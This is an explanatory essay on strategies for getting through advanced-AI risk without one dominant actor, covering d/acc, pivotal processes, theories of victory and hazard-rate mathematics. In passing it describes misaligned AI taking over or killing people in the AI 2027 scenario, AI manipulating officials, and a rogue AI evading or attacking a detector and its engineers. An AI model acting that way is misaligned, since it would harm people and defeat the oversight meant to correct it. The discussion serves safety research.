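# Plans to get through AI risk with no single actor in charge

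## What a plan without a single securing actor is

A distributed plan is a plan for ending or limiting the risks of advanced AI without giving any single state, company, institution or AI system the power to stop everyone else. It relies on many actors who hold defensive technology, have wide access to AI and check one another's power. The risks come from AI systems that match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) or far exceed them (superintelligence). Such a system might pursue goals its developers never intended and overpower them. It might also help a few people make a weapon, such as an engineered virus, that kills worldwide. One careless or hostile project could be enough to cause such a disaster, so many people who write safety plans want someone to be able to stop every such project.

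### Why many plans give the job to one actor

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that spent some two decades on technical AI safety research. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, a good long-run future. Nobody can yet describe such a future with confidence, so humanity needs a stable period to work it out. That period cannot begin while AGI might cause an existential catastrophe within a few decades, because people will make irreversible decisions badly under that kind of pressure. The immediate danger therefore has to end first. Ending it takes some technology that reduces the risk, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one in time was an early AGI confined to a small set of science and engineering tasks. The project that built it would need tight security, trustworthy command, a commitment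 to the common good and enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

MIRI meant this as a guess at how things would go if they went well. According to a follow-up, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, most of it was not MIRI's organizational plan. MIRI has since turned from technical research to raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence (MIRI, 2025).

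The claim that a single project is needed appears only near the end of MIRI's argument. Someone can accept that the danger has to end before anything else, and even that ending it takes new technology, and still doubt that one project has to hold that technology. MIRI also allowed for other routes, which it thought less likely but worth some of the world's resources.

MIRI calls the dangerous stretch the acute risk period. For AI plans, this means the time during which some actor could cause an AI catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it, so it ends once nobody can cause one or something reliably stops those who can. The entry *Acute Risk Period* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines the period more broadly. Its definition includes the risk of nuclear war, and the period ends only when humanity has spread across the stars and no single act could destroy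 everyone, so no plan about AI alone could end it.

For many authors that something is a securing actor, meaning a state, company, institution or AI system with the power to stop anyone from causing an AI catastrophe. It might be a laboratory that reaches AGI well ahead of the rest, or a world agency with inspectors and the force to back them. Some authors imagine it ending the danger with a single drastic act, called a pivotal act. The best-known example, from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is using an AGI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems train and run. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch quotes Yudkowsky's argument that stopping one laboratory would gain only some months before another company or an open-source group destroyed the world instead. Yudkowsky deliberately chose a frightening example to be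 frank about how much force the job takes. A securing actor could also work slowly, by inspecting and licensing for decades. But anyone able to carry out a pivotal act has a securing actor's power, at least for that moment.

A unipolar world has one dominant power, and a multipolar world has several comparable ones. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (Foresight Institute, 2025) treats them as the ends of a scale. At the unipolar end, one global authority controls a single superintelligent system and keeps order by surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar end, many AI agents, people and mixtures of the two cooperate through shared protocols and norms. A world where a few governments each have a national AI project would fall somewhere between. A multipolar world is not necessarily safe, since several powers with comparable AI can coexist without any defenses.

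### The three ingredients

Distributed plans combine three things in varying proportions. Any one of them could carry a plan alone, though a thin one.

- Defensive technology is whatever makes attacks fail or do less damage, such as vaccines, air filters and software without exploitable flaws. A plan with nothing else would have governments and donors pay for these things and leave the development of AI to run its course. It might hold against criminals and terrorists while defense stayed affordable, but it would do nothing to keep one company from building an AI that beats every defense.
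- Wide access to AI means that most people and organizations can use systems close to the best ones, often as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A plan with nothing else would have developers publish every model and trust the many who use them well to outwork the few who do not. It would have no answer where one attacker can do more harm than a thousand defenders can prevent.
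- A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no actor can defeat all the others. A plan with nothing else would keep a handful of states or companies roughly level in AI and count on them to resist any bid for domination. It would do little about a small group with a stolen model and no territory to retaliate against.

In theory, the three make up for one another's weaknesses. Cheap defenses protect people from small groups that no state can deter. Wide access puts AI-driven defenses into more hands and shrinks the leader's advantage, which makes the balance easier to keep. But the three also conflict, because a model that anyone can download is also available to attackers.

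### Where the proposals come from

Defensive technology has the longest history here as an explicit strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could end, including newer ones such as nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He suggested slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive matters because a vaccine that people can make before somebody releases an engineered virus is worth far more than one that comes a year later. The principle doesn't specify who should carry it out. A world government could follow it as well as a loose collection of foundations could, so it is not yet a distributed plan.

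Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, supplied the missing half in November 2023 with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thought that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not steer it the right way. He also disliked most plans for safety, because too many of them would give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it wisely (quoted in Nielsen, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, 2023). He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. Nielsen, a scientist broadly sympathetic to the essay, pointed out that safety is often a public good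 that markets undersupply, and that Buterin did not say what change to the market would correct this.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, argues that people should build technologies that shift the offense-defense balance (how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully) toward defense, without handing more power to central authorities. He expects decentralized and democratic politics to do well where defense is easy, and a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest, where it is hard. If he is right, defensive technology limits the damage from attacks and also removes the usual reason for accepting a protector.

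Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air. People carry pocket testers that are updated for the new virus within a day or so, and about 60% of them follow a basic protocol of putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home after a positive test. As a result, each case causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The numbers are fictional, but the story shows the kind of safety he wants, which comes from many small precautions with no central command.

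He also asks what remains of the program without one of its parts, and his answers give a fair idea of what he is arguing against.

- Without defense, what remains is decentralized acceleration for its own sake. This may avoid a dictatorship, but where attack is easier than defense it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and never leaves.
- Without decentralization, what remains is central control for the sake of safety. His objection is that the center is often the source of the danger, and he points to Covid, which may have come from research that several large governments funded.
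- Without acceleration, what remains is an attempt to slow technology down. He grants that this can work for a time, as with nuclear non-proliferation so far, but expects whoever cheats most to get ahead in the end.

The 2025 essay is also a partial retreat. Buterin found one criticism from AI safety researchers the most compelling: AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for good technologies to win just by growing faster. So he added rules that would make the users of AI legally liable for the harm it does, along with the companies that develop and deploy it, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks while causing a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give every data center and laboratory a financial reason to secure its own machines. In a later essay, "Balance of Power", from December 2025, he turned to the third ingredient. The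 crypto news site ForkLog reports that he called for "forced diffusion", the deliberate spreading of control over technology. The measures he proposed include common technical standards, an end to non-compete agreements, and products that work on top of dominant platforms without the owners' consent.

Critch argues against the pivotal act, in which one institution changes humanity's course by itself. A laboratory that plans to destroy other people's chips, he argues, frightens its competitors into trying to get there first. It also has to employ people who are willing to violate property law and state borders, and its own chief executive would have reason to fear them. Critch still thinks humanity may need a large change of course, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but he wants many institutions to bring it about in pieces, through a "pivotal process". His example is an "AI immune system":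 a far more secure internet, together with a network of devices that fire electromagnetic pulses at any infrastructure that appears to be running rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part, rather than one institution imposing the whole system. He assumes for the sake of argument that the system would be enough, and claims only that the distributed route is safer and more practical than the unilateral one, without predicting that it will succeed.

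The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralized AI, makes the broadest and most modest case. It grants that a multipolar world could put the means of a civilization-threatening attack into many hands, tempt one actor after another to try a takeover, and trap everyone in races that nobody wants. But it also lists the dangers of a unipolar world. The people in charge could lock in their values permanently, ruthless candidates would fight their way into power, there would be no backup after a single failure, and rivals might strike first to prevent the takeover. The institute does not try to weigh the two lists against each other. It concludes that multipolar futures deserve more study than they get, and concedes that few coherent visions of such a future exist. Its most concrete starting point is Comprehensive AI Services, a scheme in which many specialized systems each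 do bounded tasks, including building further systems, so that nobody needs to build one all-purpose superintelligence.

### What a distributed plan may contain

None of these proposals requires the absence of government. A plan has no single securing actor if no one body could, by its own decision, overrule every other actor in the world on matters of AI. Police forces easily fit such a plan, because a state's police have final authority only inside its borders, and none of the world's nearly two hundred states has final authority in all the others. National regulators fit for the same reason. They can license laboratories, demand safety tests and enforce the kind of liability that Buterin wants. But he warns that by default they would exempt their own countries' armed forces, and he considers militaries the actors most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. National rules would therefore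 leave other states to deal with some of the most dangerous actors.

A treaty can be part of a plan without a single securing actor as long as the parties enforce it themselves. States can promise to limit their AI projects, inspect one another, and respond to a breach with sanctions or harsher measures, alone or together. If the treaty organization can shut down any computing center on Earth over the host country's objections, it becomes the single securing actor. One of the parties can also fill that role, as the United States would in a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. As Buterin describes it, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to sign a limit on its computing hardware.

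Critch defines a pivotal process by how it comes about, so his immune system could still end up with a securing actor. A dozen countries could build the pulse emitters together and then let a single command decide when to fire them. Yudkowsky raised this problem in his reply to the post, demanding to know what world dictatorship would run the emitters. For the plan to stay distributed, the countries would have to share the firing decision as widely as they shared the construction. Some schemes are borderline, such as Buterin's idea of a hardware pause, in which industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed off every week. Any one of these bodies could halt the world's large AI projects, but it would need the other two to keep them running.

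## Whether such plans count as theories of victory

Air filters, liability rules and rough parity between governments could each make the world safer without ending the acute risk period. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (2024), by the AI risk research group Convergence Analysis, proposes criteria for telling a complete strategy from a collection of useful measures. It uses "theory of victory", a term from warfare, to mean a description of a safe end state and a plausible account of how to reach it.

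### The criteria

The end state must be existentially secure, which means that the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible for a very long time. As a rough threshold, Convergence Analysis says the expected time to failure should be several hundred or several thousand years. The end state must also keep humanity's options open while people slowly work out what relationship with AI they want, so a permanent tyranny would not qualify even if it were safe.

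Distributed plans are good at keeping options open, because nobody in them has the power to settle the future for everyone else. By contrast, what Convergence Analysis calls an AI leviathan is a single AI system or AI-equipped agency strong enough to enforce safety everywhere. If its builders made a mistake, it might be impossible to correct. But some choices in a distributed world are irreversible too. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy, so allowing wide access rules out some later restrictions.

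Existential security is harder because defenses must stop both this decade's attacks and attacks that nobody has imagined yet. A plan with no single actor in charge also has to specify who would notice when those defenses stop working.

A strategy for reaching the end state has to be plausible. Convergence Analysis gives an example of an implausible strategy: persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. The strategy also has to specify what people should do, so hoping that AI development runs into an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't count. Distributed plans vary in how clearly they do this. A ministry can follow the instruction "Install air filters in schools", but "Keep a balance of power" isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and two governments could both try to follow it by racing each other.

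Finally, the theory has to work across different scenarios. Convergence Analysis expects that this will take a set of conditional plans, one for each scenario. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors lead it, with two endings for each. A distributed plan suits gradual progress among many competitors, since defenders have time to put protections in place and nobody is far ahead. If one developer pulls away quickly, the plan needs another instruction, which could be to slow the leader down, make it share its technology, or accept a securing actor after all. That last option would mean abandoning the distributed approach.

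### The verdict on defensive acceleration

Convergence Analysis compares three candidate theories of victory without choosing between them: an indefinite moratorium on AI beyond some threshold, an AI leviathan, and defensive acceleration (Buterin's d/acc). It rates defensive acceleration well as an end state because, if defense stays ahead of offense indefinitely, the risk from AI might become negligible, and people would have to postpone some offensive technologies but not give any up permanently. The claim about risk is nearly true by definition, since it assumes that defense stays ahead indefinitely, which is what the plan has to achieve.

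The doubts are about the strategy. Private companies lead AI development and have little financial reason to build defenses in the right order. It's often unclear which defensive technologies should come first, and sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will mostly help attackers or defenders. If the plan also requires countries to jointly slow offensive AI, it faces the same problem as a moratorium, because each country gains by continuing while the others stop.

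The group's remedy is for governments to fund large research budgets, give companies financial incentives and ban offensive technologies outright. The spending fits easily into a distributed plan, because any country can start alone and others benefit, but a ban binds only the country that passes it unless many states agree to enforce it. Convergence Analysis also considers a developer with a large lead that builds defenses and gives them to everyone. The end state would be distributed, but for some years the world would depend on one very powerful actor keeping its promise to share.

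Its overall judgment is that defensive acceleration is "plausible, but challenging", and perhaps better as a complement to another plan, such as a moratorium, than alone. The two would fit together fairly well, because a moratorium would give defenders time and their defenses would limit the damage if somebody broke it. Buterin's proposed liability rules and hardware pause already go partway toward combining them.

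Some parts of a distributed plan combine less well with other strategies. Convergence Analysis warns that work against one threat can undermine work against another, and prefers measures that serve several theories of victory. Vaccines and secure software would help under almost any of them. Publishing the most capable models would help defenders in a distributed world but would make a moratorium much harder to enforce.

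### Deterrence and the multipolar standoff

Convergence Analysis disagrees that a balance of power has served as an end state by itself for nuclear weapons, a precedent someone might cite in hoping that it could do so for AI. Under mutually assured destruction, each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would destroy it in return, which works only if governments behave more or less rationally. The group acknowledges that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but eight decades is well short of the several hundred years it asks for. It suggests in a footnote that states with advanced AI might come closer to being the rational actors the theory assumes.

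The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. Nuclear weapons can only deter other nuclear weapons, while AI can also strengthen defenses, so an AI standoff need not rest on threats alone. But a country building superintelligence might end the world by accident, which isn't a risk of building nuclear weapons, and the threat of retaliation does nothing to prevent an accident.

One commenter on the essay proposed a standoff in which a few AI powers avoid conflict, either because they get along or because each could destroy the others, but conceded that it might not be robust enough to include. Another replied that it was not robust at all, because each power would have a strong reason to race for more intelligence, and rapid progress would end the standoff within a few years. The second commenter gave no evidence for that speed, and powers that advance at the same pace might keep their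 balance for longer. But the balance would have to survive a long series of new technologies, any of which could give one side the advantage. A standoff of a few years could still be a useful stage on the way to an end state, if the plan covers what the powers do with the time.

### Whether many ordinary acts can add up

A strategy with no one in charge is plausible only if separate steps by many institutions can produce a change as large as ending the acute risk period. Critch thinks they can, but Yudkowsky doubts it.

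Critch and Yudkowsky start from the same point. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky considers whether a developer could do something with an AGI that is weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to keep every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He thinks nothing does both, because preventing anyone else from building an AGI takes a great deal of power, and an AI with that much power would need something other than weakness to make it safe. Critch agrees, and takes this as a reason to divide the task among many institutions.

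Critch made a related argument earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. If a group of friends has settled on a restaurant, it can be easier to persuade all of them not to go than to persuade just one. Similarly, shutting down one AI company may not stop a dangerous trend, and may be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies work under. The example makes it plausible that collective change is sometimes easier, but it is less useful for thinking about rival states, which have more at stake than the friends do.

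In reply, Yudkowsky mostly demanded detail. He asked whether the "way more secure" internet in Critch's AI immune system meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten everything to be unhackable, even through flaws in the chips. He also asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought a plan can sound gentle because its author has left the coercive parts vague, so nobody can judge whether Critch's proposal is less frightening until Critch makes it more specific.

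Other commenters tried to supply some specifics. One, who had worked on hardware and software systems, sketched a detector for rogue AI in which a cluster of machines inspects internet traffic and can send only tightly limited alerts to an isolated supervisor, and people review each alert before anything happens. Another listed four ways it could turn out.

- If the detector is imprecise and quick to act, it shuts down computers everywhere.
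- If it is imprecise and slow to act, a rogue AI gets past it.
- If it is precise and never changes, its designers must have solved a very hard problem correctly the first time.
- If it is precise because engineers keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the engineers or the updates.

The first commenter also suspected that the pulse emitters would in practice resemble missiles, and asked whether a system based in the United States would fire one at a suspected AI in China. Critch had set aside whether the immune system would work, so these objections don't refute his preference for distributed action. But when people filled in the details, they raised the same questions about force that he had hoped to avoid by giving up the pivotal act.

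A further objection was that "safer" can mean either less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. The commenter's example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Dividing the work of preventing an AI catastrophe among many institutions could similarly make them less likely to cause one themselves but more likely to act too late. The commenter expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody learning to build one, so adding extra steps seemed close to suicidal.

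Another commenter thought looking for pivotal acts makes people overlook small changes that accumulate, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The commenter traced much of the dispute to whether people expect history to change course gradually or suddenly. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will become dangerous. Critch doesn't predict success, so he is recommending a way of working rather than offering a theory of victory.

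### Kokotajlo's request for a full scenario

The demand for detail came up again, more constructively, in July 2025, when Buterin published an essay responding to AI 2027. In that scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote, companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In its darker ending, the leading AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin accepted the scenario's technology for the sake of argument, but objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are.

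Buterin named three conditions for his defenses to work. Many local authorities, rather than puppets of the leading AI, must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thought the first condition might or might not be met, depending on choices over the next few years.

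He also accepted a standard well below victory. He argued that an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that was likely to fail at least partly. This is deterrence again, with an AI in place of a hostile state. The theory may fit a calculating AI better than a frightened general, but the AI has no reason to hold back once it becomes confident of winning.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin point by point and then challenged him to write his own version of the scenario. He asked for a page on defensive technologies and other preparations people could start now, and a page on where events begin to diverge from AI 2027. Another one to three pages, running to about 2035, would show how the misaligned AIs of the leading American and Chinese companies fail to take over even though political and corporate leaders trust them. Buterin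 could instead explain why the leaders never come to trust them.

Kokotajlo predicted that the attempt would expose gaps, though he hoped to be wrong. One of his examples was Buterin's idea of personal AI systems that help officials resist manipulation by a more intelligent AI. In AI 2027, nobody can build such a tool until 2028, and by then the leading company and its AI may already be undermining anyone who tries. He made a similar request to Tom Davidson, who had argued in the same discussion that people could strike deals with some misaligned AIs against others.

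The Foresight Institute has published something close to what Kokotajlo asked for. Its AI Pathways project includes a d/acc scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who consulted Buterin among others. According to the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, the scenario runs to 2035 and is a starting point for criticism rather than a prediction. In it, local power grids earn money by trading electricity and can disconnect when the main grid fails, and container farms back up large-scale agriculture. One reader objected that batteries able to store several days of power are still far too expensive, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. The forecasting site Metaculus has posted questions about the scenario's milestones, so people can check parts of it against events.

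However, the Future of Life Institute, which interviewed Erkers, describes the two AI Pathways scenarios as alternatives to the default race toward AGI. Kokotajlo wanted to see the defenses hold in a world where that race goes ahead and the winner is misaligned, so a convincing account of a world that avoids the race would not answer his question.

Kokotajlo's group later did for its preferred plan what he had asked Buterin to do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation as a story in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan is led by states, and it was detailed enough to draw specific criticism. One reader argued that controls on giant data centers would fail if somebody published a method for running superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others answered that the plan also slows research on algorithms, and questioned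 how likely such a discovery is without enormous computing power.

To write a detailed story, an author must say who will build each defense and when, which a list of promising technologies does not require. But the detail is not evidence that the story's events are likely, and each added step is another that could fail.

### Safety as a continual process

Convergence Analysis also considers the objection that there may be no endgame, and that managing AI risk may be a continual process, like managing fires or disease, in which the risk never becomes negligible. The group replies that this is not good enough when a single failure is irreversible, because any risk that stays above a negligible level makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time.

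This rules out living with a constant yearly risk forever, but not continual work to reduce it. The group's standard allows the risk to keep falling after the end state begins, so a process that kept lowering the yearly risk could meet it. A distributed world would probably have to work this way, since attackers will keep finding new methods. Its supporters then need a reason to expect defenders to improve faster than attackers for centuries.

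Plans that rely on a securing actor have a similar problem. Buterin notes that even in the happier ending of AI 2027, humanity's survival depends on one superintelligent mind staying aligned, with no clear way to end that dependence. If the actor were a world agency, people would have to guard it against corruption for as long as it existed.

### What a testable plan would specify

Buterin's proposal to protect officials from manipulation is a useful example because it is concrete enough to show what is missing. Its supporters would have to specify four things to make it testable.

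- **The end state.** "Defense wins" is too vague to check. A better version would be that officials who use an independent AI adviser reject a stronger AI's false claims in nearly all trials, and that this remains true as both systems improve.
- **The path.** The advisers have to be in use before AI systems become persuasive enough to capture the people who would approve them. If the technology for the advisers arrives only in 2028 and the danger arrives in 2027, the plan fails on its own schedule.
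- **Who does each step.** Somebody other than the leading AI company has to build the advisers, somebody has to pay, and the officials have to want them. Each needs a reason to act that doesn't depend on everyone already agreeing about the danger.
- **What happens when a step fails.** If the advisers arrive late or turn out to be unreliable, governments could suspend the use of the strongest systems until something better exists. The plan has to say who can order that and what happens if one country refuses. If the answer is a body that can overrule every country, the plan has a securing actor after all, held in reserve for emergencies.

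## Ending the risk or keeping it small forever

A distributed plan would probably leave some risk of catastrophe every year, because no one actor could stop all the others. Whether humanity could live with that risk depends first on how it adds up over the years.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate, h, is the chance of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If it is 1% in one year and 2% in the next, the chance of getting through both is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%. Cutting time into ever shorter intervals turns this multiplication into a formula for S(t), the chance of surviving to year t:

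S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve up to year t. An area of 0.1 means a survival chance of about 90%, and an area of 1 means about 37%. Under the formula, humanity has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe only if the area over all future time is finite (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*).

The table shows the chance of catastrophe for four hazards that all start at 1% a year.

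| Hazard after t years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 63% | over 99.9% | certain |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% ÷ (1 + t/10) | 21% | 37% | certain |
| 1% ÷ (1 + t/10)² | 9% | 9% | 10% |

With a constant hazard of 0.01 per year, the area under the hazard curve after a century is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which gives about a 37% chance of survival. Each further century multiplies that chance by 37% again.

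If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the area under the hazard curve never exceeds 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the total chance of catastrophe stays at or below about 13%. *Survival Strategies* explains that if each year's hazard is b times the previous year's, surviving forever is only as hard as surviving 1/(1 − b) years at the starting hazard. Halving every ten years makes b about 0.93, so an endless future carries the same risk as about 15 years at 1%.

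The third hazard, 0.01/(1 + t/10), also keeps falling, to 0.5% after ten years and about 0.01% after a thousand. But the area under it is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), which grows without limit, so the chance of survival still tends to zero, though very slowly. It is about 63% after 1,000 years, 50% after 10,000 and 32% after a million. For anyone planning a few centuries ahead, the risk in the first hundred years matters far more than the infinite area.

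Steady improvement may not be enough for Buterin's d/acc, which relies on defense outpacing offense. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is a danger that grows as (1 + t)ᵏ, multiplied by a protective factor that shrinks as (1 + t)⁻². The hazard falls every year whether k is 0.5 or 1.5, but the total area under the hazard curve is finite in the first case and infinite in the second. Defenders gain on attackers in both cases, but they gain fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only in the first.

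An argument in the same paper seems to favor the "acc" in d/acc. If the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, stopping progress freezes the hazard at its present level, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain, while faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This helps only if later technology is safer, and the authors concede that their simplest model gives no reason to expect that. Their fuller model gives one, because a planner who weighs consumption against safety gives up more consumption for safety as society gets richer, so the hazard rises and then falls. But a distributed world has no such planner. Each country pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit, so the world could become rich without becoming as careful as the model predicts.

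### Whether a tiny constant risk would do

The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. According to *What is existential security*, an EA Forum post that collects the relevant passages from his book *The Precipice*, humanity has to preserve its potential by escaping the dangers of the next few decades, and then protect it by building safeguards that last.

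Ord thinks of the risk over the whole future as a budget that each generation can spend only once. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be slightly over 90%. His starting risk of 1% per century is about a hundredth of the 1% per year in the table.

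He gives two reasons why a continual decline may be easier than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the risks protect many later centuries at once, and people may eventually run out of dangerous technologies to invent. A distributed plan depends more on the second reason than a centralized one does, because nobody can halt the invention of new weapons. Defenders could eventually deal with a limited number of them, but they would have to stay ahead of an endless supply forever.

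The risk may also never decline. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and at that rate humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, notes that if the risk stays high, humanity will probably go extinct relatively soon whatever people do now.

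The hazard doesn't strictly have to keep falling if it is low enough. *What is existential security* gives the example of a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. By then, some physical limit might have ended humanity anyway.

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post by Convergence Analysis, argued that a theory of victory should keep reducing the yearly risk, not merely hold it at a low level. A commenter replied that a constant rate would be fine if the expected time to failure were many millions of years, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the rate that low. The post's author accepted the first claim but questioned the second, suggesting that nuclear risk after the fall of the Soviet Union may have been acceptable provided it kept falling, which it did not.

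The commenter's math is right. We can judge how demanding the standard is by comparing it with the risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes, which an estimate cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner puts below one in 870,000 per year. A human-made risk of one in a million per year would add only 0.1% over a thousand years. But a distributed world would be unlikely to get the risk that low and keep it there unless its defenses kept improving.

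Convergence Analysis's rough threshold is far weaker. An expected time to failure of a thousand years would meet it, but if the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe would be 10% in the first century and 63% in the first thousand years. That yearly risk is acceptable only as a starting point, if it then falls.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, described in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, helps to tell which risks can fall. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. A step risk comes from moving to a new condition, and moving slowly does not necessarily make it larger or smaller. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential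 Risk?* (2022), the total risk would jump at that point and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the superintelligence could prevent all others.

A risky step can be worth taking to escape a bad state. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers the interests of people alive now, who will die of other causes if they wait too long.

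AI development involves both state risk and step risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a frontier laboratory, separates the risk of operating the current AI model from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the existing models remain in use and still carry state risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses similar assumptions, this remaining risk falls during the pause as safety researchers learn more.

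*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a baseline 75% chance of catastrophe during unpaused development, with step risk contributing half of the cumulative hazard. Removing all the step risk and changing nothing else would still leave a 50% chance. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so it is a judgment rather than a measurement. But the calculation shows why pausing new training would not be enough if the models already in use were dangerous.

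### What a distributed plan leaves behind

A distributed plan leaves a state risk for as long as several actors can cause a catastrophe, and the risk grows with their number. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which each actor with a lethal technology has the same small chance per year of using it to end civilization. Suppose that with a constant number of actors, civilization has an even chance of ending within 600 years. If the number instead grows by 1% a year, civilization has an even chance of ending within about 190 years. The most extreme cases of this kind are the subject of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology may make civilization's destruction likely unless society becomes far better at preventing it.

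The model assumes that protection stays the same while the number of actors grows. Distributed plans don't fit that assumption, because they would also give those actors better defenses. But if the number of potential attackers grows by 1% a year, defenders have to cut the danger from each one by about 1% a year to keep the total danger constant, and by more to reduce it.

The plan also leaves many separate steps. One proposal that Gan examines, from the AI Futures Project, would limit each frontier company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. One company at that limit for a year would create an 11% chance of catastrophe, and five would create about a 45% chance if their risks were independent. Companies can learn from one another's mistakes, which would make later steps safer, but only if someone survives the first mistake.

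But a distributed world has backups. *Survival Strategies* shows that someone who keeps copying data onto independent hard drives can make its permanent loss unlikely, even though each drive will eventually fail. Similarly, if one government falls to a coup, other governments can shelter the coup's opponents and resist the new regime.

Whether having many actors helps depends on how a catastrophe happens. Suppose each of five actors has an independent 10% chance of failing. The risk of catastrophe is one in 100,000 if all five must fail, but 41% if a single failure is enough. A worldwide tyranny is closer to the first case, because every independent power has to fall. An escaped superintelligence or an engineered pandemic is closer to the second, unless the other actors' defenses can contain it. The case for a distributed plan therefore depends heavily on defensive technology that keeps local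 disasters from becoming worldwide ones.

### The enforcer's own hazard

A securing actor is appealing because it might turn a state risk into a step risk. Humanity would take one dangerous step by putting that actor in charge, and the hazard would then fall to almost nothing. This would be a strong argument if the actor posed no hazard of its own.

The step itself could be very dangerous. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Excluded countries that saw this coming might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project. The note recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but a project that could soon disarm every army might struggle to make those assurances believable.

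If the enforcer is an AI, its builders could have given it the wrong goals. This is mostly a step risk as long as the goals stay fixed, but every major upgrade would be a new step. A superintelligence also has to choose to keep the hazard low. In the model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), if transformative AI runs the world and does nothing about existential risk, the world becomes more dangerous as growth speeds up.

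If people control the enforcer, somebody can capture it. Forethought warns that a company's chief executive could outwit or collude with the board and become a de facto dictator. It prefers a project run by several democratic governments, which can oppose any member that turns authoritarian. Their agreement would be interim, and they would have to renegotiate it after a set time. These safeguards lower the risk of capture by dividing control within the enforcer, the same remedy that distributed plans use.

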